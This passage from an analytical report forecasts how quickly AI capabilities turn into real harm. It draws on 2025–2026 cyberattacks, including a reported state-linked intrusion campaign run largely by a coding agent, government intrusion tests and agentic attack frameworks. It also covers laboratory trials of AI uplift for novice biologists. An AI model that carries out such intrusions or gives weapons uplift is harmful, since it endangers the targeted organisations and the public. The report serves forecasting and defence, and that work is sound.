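The main disagreement that evidence could settle is whether better AI shortens the delays in organisations. An agent that can operate a firm's existing software, read its files and learn from its staff would require the firm to reorganise less than earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this learning to happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, because so much knowledge is unwritten and companies guard their data. Faster growth in the share of working hours assisted by AI would be evidence against their view, but growth in the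 number of users would not.

### Whether slow diffusion protects against misuse

A criminal group needs no regulator's approval, has no customers to reassure and can often use a new tool without changing its working practices. The obstacles that slow a hospital's adoption of AI therefore do little to slow someone attacking it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They wrote this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of the risks. They had already written in their guide that readers could consistently accept their economic argument but reject their argument about safety.

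Their argument about misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks. They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. They therefore argue that the main defences should be where attacks arrive, such as email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders of dangerous materials. Defenders can also use AI. For years, free programs have searched for software flaws far faster than people can. These programs became standard defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

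Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting access to models gains little time, since open-weight models are only months behind the restricted ones. This is consistent with AISI's estimates for cybersecurity skills. They would rather governments spent money helping schools, hospitals, power grids and small public bodies defend themselves. They do not expect this to go smoothly, and they call the US government's record on such work underwhelming.

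This is a serious case for better defences, but it is hard to reconcile with their account of how slowly organisations change. If attackers adopt a capability in months and defenders take years, slow diffusion makes the danger worse. A hospital, for example, has to find money, staff and a quiet period to replace a vulnerable system. Their own guide notes that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

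The number of potential attackers also affects how soon one of them is likely to adopt AI. An economist wants to know when a typical firm will use AI, whereas a security planner may need to know when the first capable group will. As an invented example, suppose 200 groups could carry out a certain attack with AI's help, and each independently has a 1% chance of having adopted AI by a given date. The chance that at least one has adopted it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With only 20 such groups, it would be about 18%.

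For a harm that needs only one group, the earliest adopters matter far more than the average. In autumn 2023 only 3.7% of firms used AI, but in a country with roughly six million employers that was more than 200,000 firms. The total harm from crimes like fraud still grows as more criminals learn the method. Attackers also face delays, as the Arup fraudsters did, but a forecaster has to estimate those from what attackers do.

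## Cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026 as a test case

Hacking should have one of the shortest deployment lags, because attackers work on software, can often try again after a failure, and need nobody's approval. From late 2025 to the end of 2026, companies and governments recorded enough of the steps between demonstration and harm to put dates on them. AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026, between one month and a year after the demonstrations that might explain the rise. As of early December 2026, there was no clear public case of attackers using the most advanced AI abilities.

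### The first largely automated campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a handful of important decisions. The group got into only a few of the organisations. It relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. Some of the passwords in the model's reports did not work.

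This first use came soon after models gained the underlying skills. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025. The campaign was under way at most five months after a model first completed one, though the attackers may not have needed a model that skilled.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

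Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model, and up to $100 million in credits, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it, and the evidence for a leap is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the trend had simply continued, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have been expected in about November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to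 May 2027.

Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and partly to older benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly produced fewer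 false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

April 2026 is a fair date for the first demonstration that AI could reliably build exploits, but AI could find flaws in bulk before then.

### What the simulated networks left out

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a later version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10.

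AISI noted that these networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of the OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

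| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place from 10 to 13 November. In seven months, the best result had gone from three successes in ten on a weakly defended network to success every time on a hardened one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

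Some of the earlier limits remained. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that users of the public version would face. The result makes it much harder to argue that ordinary security controls alone would stop such a model, but nobody has shown how well it would do against defenders who notice an intrusion and respond.

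### The rise from September 2026

Meanwhile, other attackers were getting better tools. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, followed in August by GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits without human help. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a 24 November post on defending against AI agents, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Security companies were also tracking the increase, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

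Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run security tools by itself. Security professionals had designed these programs to test their clients' defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

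*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks put services out of action, while others gave the attackers access to a network for later use.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But in the same post it credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the uplift comes from how attackers use familiar tools. An agent works faster than a person, checks every opening, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run.

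### Which demonstration the rise followed

The table counts the calendar months from each possible starting event to the rise, and to the NCSC's announcement of it.

| Starting event | Date | To the start of the rise, September 2026 | To the announcement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic notices the espionage campaign | September 2025 | 12 months | 14 months |
| Anthropic reports the campaign | November 2025 | 10 months | 12 months |
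| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 5 months | 7 months |
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3 months | 5 months |
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 1 month | 3 months |

The espionage campaign is the closest match for the attacks of autumn 2026, because in both cases an AI agent used ordinary tools with little supervision. If the campaign is taken as the starting point, about a year passed between the first known use by a state-backed group and use by many attackers in several sectors. The main changes in that year were in cost and access. The espionage group had depended on Claude accounts, which Anthropic could close, but by September 2026 attackers could run capable models that no developer controlled.

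The three months from GLM-5.2 may be a better measure of how quickly attackers respond once a good enough open model exists. This is harder to establish because the NCSC did not name the models involved, and attackers who bought access from resellers would not have needed an open model. GLM-5.3 came out too late to have started the rise, but it may have contributed later.

The wave of attacks that the NCSC described came five months after Mythos Preview, but it did not depend on the model's main advance, which was in building exploits. The attacks used abilities that earlier models already had, at lower cost. Five months is therefore not the lag for Mythos-level attacks. That lag had reached almost eight months by early December 2026 and had not yet ended.

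That figure could be too long, because the NCSC can count only attacks that somebody notices. It described the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, and warned that future ones might be stealthier. A group using a stronger model carefully could have been active for months without appearing in any public account. The noise also shows why it mattered that AISI's tests had no defenders. A model can trigger alarms in such a simulation without consequence, but in a real company it may be caught.

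### How long the rise took to become visible

British officials did not see the increase straight away. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September.

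The announcement therefore came 8 to 12 weeks after the rise began. Victims need time to discover a break-in, investigate it and report it, and an agency then has to recognise a pattern across many cases. Part of the apparent delay may also come from officials counting different things. The earlier statements compared attacks with the surge in newly discovered flaws, while the later one concerned AI-assisted attacks on old weaknesses, so both could have been true at once.

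Either way, a lack of public reports is weak evidence that attackers have not used AI in the most recent two or three months. A forecaster who concluded on 3 November that attackers had not yet started using AI would have been wrong, because they had started at least a month earlier.

The size of the rise is also unknown, because it was described only as "marked". In April the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to Daily Maverick (2026). A comparable figure for the autumn would help show whether AI had produced more serious attacks or mostly a larger number of minor ones.

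### The race to fix flaws first

Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, shows how much a prepared organisation could do with that time. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in the Firefox 150 release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity.

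Mozilla moved so fast because it had started earlier. Anthropic had sent it a first batch of bugs in February, and Mozilla then built a system that used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code, test each suspected bug and pass real ones to engineers. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap the model. People still had to make the repairs, and more than 100 contributed code. Small volunteer projects could not have assembled a team of that size, even with free access to the model.

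A published security fix protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Turning that information into an exploit used to take long enough to give users a chance to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI shortens this process. The Anthropic researchers gave models recent security fixes for Firefox and Windows and asked them to build exploits for the flaws. The table compares their results with older cases they cite and a judgement from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025.

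| Case | Time from fix or disclosure | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days | Worldwide attack |
| 25 flaws analysed by the security firm Mandiant, 2020 | A month or more for 16 of them | Exploitation of known flaws |
| Citrix Bleed, 2023 | About two weeks | Public exploit |
| NCSC judgement, May 2025 | "Days" | Intelligence assessment |
| Mythos Preview on 18 Firefox fixes, 2026 | Under an hour for the first exploit, about 12 hours for eight | Laboratory test |

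Mythos Preview built another eight complete exploits, at about $2,000 each, in tests on 21 Windows flaws. None of the other models tested built a complete exploit for Windows, although Claude Opus 4.8 built two for Firefox.

The first and last rows of the table measure different things. WannaCry's 59 days include everything its makers did before launching the attack, whereas the laboratory time covers only writing an exploit. Xiao and colleagues note that attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They tested one component of Firefox on its own, and Mozilla says that a single serious bug is usually not enough to take over the whole browser. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has limited access to the machine. AI is not the only cause of the long-term fall in the interval. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* already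 described it as shrinking in January 2024, before any of these models existed.

Even with those reservations, building an exploit in hours is much faster than most organisations update. The Firefox fixes became public a median of 19 days before users received them in a release. Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. A company that finishes updating on day 11 is never exposed if attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, but is exposed for ten and a half days if they need 12 hours. A company that takes 60 days is exposed for 30 days in the first case and almost all 60 in the second. Faster exploits therefore remove much of the protection that prompt updating used to give.

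The number of fixes adds to the burden. Horne said in November that major suppliers were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers, had received more than 1,000 fixes in a month. A fix makes software safer only after someone installs it. According to the NCSC, even state-linked attackers often used flaws for which a fix had long been available.

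Some defences do not depend on winning this race. Mozilla had earlier redesigned part of Firefox to rule out one type of attack, and its logs show that AI models tried that attack many times without success. The NCSC said that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen in the autumn.

Its officials differ in emphasis on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. In its annual report, the agency expects defenders to keep the underlying advantage because they control their own systems, provided that they invest in using it. The evidence from 2026 fits both views. Mozilla used this advantage within weeks, while many of the victims in the autumn had not fixed well-known weaknesses.

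### How the NCSC's forecasts turned out

The NCSC has published dated forecasts since January 2024, so they can be checked. On its fixed probability scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35% and "almost certain" means about 95% or more. The June 2026 forecast below comes from Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

| Published | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
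|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks are unlikely before 2025 | Consistent with events, since the first known largely automated campaign came in September 2025 |
| January 2024 | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Hard to score, but the "marked rise" began eight months after the period ended |
| May 2025 | Most groups will use or adapt commercial and open-source models | Correct |
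| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027, and skilled people will stay involved | Overtaken in tests, with no clear public case among attackers |
| May 2025 | AI will almost certainly shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation by 2027 | Supported by laboratory tests |
| June 2026 | Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Attacks on known weaknesses rose about three months later |

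The NCSC was right about the kind of change to expect. In both 2024 and 2025, it predicted that AI would improve existing methods rather than create new ones, and the attacks of autumn 2026 fit that description well. It was less successful at predicting speed, though its forecast about fully automated attacks is hard to judge. AI capabilities had exceeded that forecast by November 2026 if it was about what AI could do, but it may still prove correct if it was about what attackers would do. Even a clear failure would not show that the NCSC had judged the odds badly, because "unlikely" allowed for up to about a one in three chance.

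The June forecast may also have been too slow because it allowed until 2028 for something that at least partly began in September. Also in June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries including Britain, gave a more accurate timetable when it warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months, not years.

The NCSC's latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. Martin reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that by then criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure, locking up data and demanding payment. It also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their operations. After the AISI result in December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which it urged all organisations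 to reconsider their risks without waiting for attackers to catch up with the tests.

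## Biological weapons, where physical work sets the pace

Hackers can test an attack on their own computers in seconds and change it as often as they like. Biologists may wait days for cells to grow before they learn whether an experiment worked, and often they can't tell why it failed. Expert-level answers from a model should therefore take longer to lead to a biological weapon than to a cyberattack. Researchers disagree about how much longer, partly because the best laboratory evidence comes from models released by mid-2025.

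### What written instructions leave out

Someone with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment, a suitable room and time to fail repeatedly. They also need *tacit knowledge*, skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes several forms of it. Experts have judgement that they could write down but usually don't. They have also learned hand movements that no text conveys well. Other knowledge is split among the members of a team, who each know part of the job.

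In the article, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, estimates how long a beginner needs to learn each skill. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a whole procedure and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. If these estimates are right, manual technique, which language models are least able to teach, is the quickest skill to learn, and models may increasingly be able to supply the judgement that takes longest to develop.

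### Tests of written troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures the ability to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that its makers came from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. o3 beat 94% of the virologists on those questions.

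The VCT is closer to practical work than a textbook exam is. In the version described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions include images. But for each question, an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and described them in technical language. Beginners have to do this themselves, and may not recognise a wrong answer. The score is therefore a much better measure of what a model knows than of how much it would help a beginner.

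Language models do help beginners a lot with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of digital biology tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models still did worse than the models alone, so they were not making full use of them.

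### Trials of planning

Developers have also tested whether AI helps people write plans. In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Biologists who had access to the model scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy than those who didn't, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

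In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants wrote plans to acquire a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days. One group used only the internet, another also had Claude without its safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, but such a ratio means little without the underlying scores. Anthropic had set its threshold for serious concern at five times the internet group's score, which was 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%.

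Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a harder task. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the attempt.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number of attempts | Average critical failures |
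|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt still had two critical failures. The groups were small, and the newer Opus model did worse than the older Opus 4.5, whose group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The improvement with Mythos Preview is therefore suggestive, but too uncertain to predict when failures would reach zero. Anthropic also warns that a large "protocol-to-execution gap" would remain after a perfect score, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

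AISI reported stronger results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* says that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, and that AISI used a real laboratory in its testing. AISI also said that, with a model's help, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", which involve physical work with biological materials. This finding is important evidence of what some people can do, but it does not show how many would have succeeded without the model.

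### The randomised laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to compare people doing the physical work with and without AI. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Participants worked for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

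The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. Participants got a stocked laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no procedures or human help. Three core tasks used safer materials to represent the main stages of building a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

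| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have greatly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of 19% and 40%. At the low rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

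They later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit was about 86%. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. These models most likely gave these users a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

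The participants' behaviour suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Participants who used the models more were not noticeably more likely to succeed at growing cells, so access to the models was not the main constraint.

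Averages also don't show how capable the best beginners were. At least 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group both assembled DNA and produced the virus. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, only about 2% and 3% would have done so, which means the same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. For a planner worried about one determined attacker, those people matter more than the typical participant.

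In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But an attacker could spend longer than 156 hours and work with other people.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A later paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, analyses the participants' conversations with the models about the DNA task. Its analysis weakens the idea that poor manual skill caused most of the failures. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

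The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly. Many of them had asked for both right and wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole AI group. The models often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

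If all 60 had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group, roughly a third, would have completed the task. That is probably optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the physical work. Repeating the trial with newer models could test this estimate. If those models give correct advice, a success rate still near 16% would mean that hands-on skill is the main obstacle, while a doubled rate would mean that much of the original result came from weak models.

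### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had hundreds of millions of dollars and scientifically trained members, including a biologist who had studied at Kyoto University. In the early 1990s it tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but no one is known to have fallen ill. Genetic analysis later matched the bacteria to a strain used in animal vaccines. The sect had more success with chemical weapons, killing more than 20 people in two attacks with the nerve agent sarin.

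Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for a 2011 study of the sect. They concluded that biological weapons had been harder for it to develop than chemical ones, but they took no comfort in its failure and compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette. At least one of the sect's problems, the harmless strain, arguably came from a lack of knowledge, so a better adviser might have caught it.

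With far more people and time, the Soviet Union produced weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. It signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded a programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

Even within the Soviet program, knowledge moved slowly between sites. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a plant in Kazakhstan needed years to reproduce an anthrax weapon that another Soviet site had already developed, although it received documents and experienced staff. She infers that success depends on stable teams and good management as well as individual skill, and that secrecy undermines teams and management by keeping scientists from talking to one another. A language model could replace some of those conversations,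 but it would not build trust within a group or keep the group's laboratory running.

These programmes are a poor basis for a numerical estimate of the lag. They are few, governments and sects hid much of what they did, and both cases predate mail-order DNA and modern laboratory kits. But they show that money and scientific training were not enough for one group, and that a state overcame the difficulties by spending heavily for years.

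### How much delay to allow

People who expect a long delay think better advice will remove one obstacle but leave others. A novice who no longer chooses the wrong materials still has to keep cells alive, notice contamination and repeat failed steps. On this view, a model could go from expert-level to perfect on the VCT without many more beginners finishing the work. The laboratory trial and the Soviet experience both support this position.

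Others argue that basic laboratory work is a smaller obstacle than outsiders imagine. Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international engineering biology competition. This is evidence that many people can learn the skills, but not that they can learn them alone, since these students usually have teachers and colleagues. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already concluded that models could guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons.

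Automation could remove some of the handwork. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on three tasks, including writing programs for robots that handle liquids, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high made a robot assemble DNA correctly. The agents were weaker on the task that needed new reasoning instead of published methods. OpenAI's newest models have undergone broader tests, but *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra did laboratory work only in simulation.

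A robot replaces skilled manual work, but somebody still has to buy or rent it, supply it and deal with its faults. Paying a contract laboratory avoids these tasks but gives the laboratory a chance to ask what the order is for. Outsourcing therefore shortens the lag most where laboratories do not check their customers.

Repeating the randomised trial with current models would do the most to settle the argument, if the new trial is big enough. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 25%, and about 300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 14%. A trial the size of the first could therefore detect a large rise but could easily miss a doubling.

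Active Site plans to repeat its study, but by early December 2026 it had not published results with newer models. In a post on the lessons of the trial, METR (2026) explains why such evidence arrives late: the study cost US$1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. On METR's software tasks, an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon more than seven times as long as GPT-5's, although GPT-5 had been added to the trial only eight months before Mythos Preview was announced. Software results do not translate directly to the laboratory, but the models in the trial are clearly out of date.

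Trained biologists may matter more than novices because they need less help and can spot bad advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training may increase how much people benefit from AI. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). No comparable public laboratory trial has tested experienced biologists, so the delay is least well measured for the users most likely to succeed.

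### What forecasters expect

Before Active Site released its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for success at all three core tasks.

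| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners, though 17 people are too few to be sure.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did US$1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

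The forecasters expected slow progress in the laboratory. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They made the laboratory forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the effect of bad advice. If that analysis is right, the forecasts look low.

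Experts may raise their risk estimates less when an AI does well on a written test than they predicted they would. An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By the time of the later survey, o3 had beaten most individual virologists on the VCT, yet the median was still 0.3%. However, the two surveys used different groups and slightly different questions, and beating individuals is not the same as matching a top team.

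*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Active Site's results make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could help that many more people succeed. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates between the groups, calculated from the number of people who succeeded, reaches only about 7 percentage points in AI's favour, and the tasks were easier than making influenza.

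## Turning a demonstration into a forecast

The lag between demonstration and real-world use differs so much across hacking, laboratory biology and office work that no single average fits all three. A forecaster does better to list the steps that remain in a particular case and estimate how long each will take. The forecast is only as good as those estimates, but two people who disagree about a date can find the step they disagree about.

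### The method

1. Name the user, the end event and the standard the user needs.
2. List everything that still has to happen before that event.
3. Mark which stages can run at the same time. If one stage has to wait for another, their lengths add up. If they run at once, only the longest counts.
4. Give each stage a short length, with a 10% chance that it takes less time, a middle length that is as likely to be too long as too short, and a long length, with a 10% chance that it takes more.
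5. Combine the stages. A shortcut from oil exploration treats the three lengths as the only possibilities, with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. The forecaster then works out the total for every combination. (A computer can do this more smoothly by drawing thousands of random lengths for each stage, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.)
6. Estimate separately the chance that the event never happens.

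Suppose a public model can convert an old business program into a modern programming language, and succeeds half the time in a test. A small contractor that does such conversions for clients has to redo every failure by hand, so it wants a success rate of 80% before it relies on the model for paid work.

For the physical case, suppose a robot has wired one house, built inside a laboratory, with engineers standing by. The user is a building firm, and the end event is the first sale of a house that a robot wired without an electrician having to redo the work.

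| Case | Stage | Short | Middle | Long | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code conversion | Better models | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months | From the start |
| Code conversion | Connecting the model and writing checks | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | From the start |
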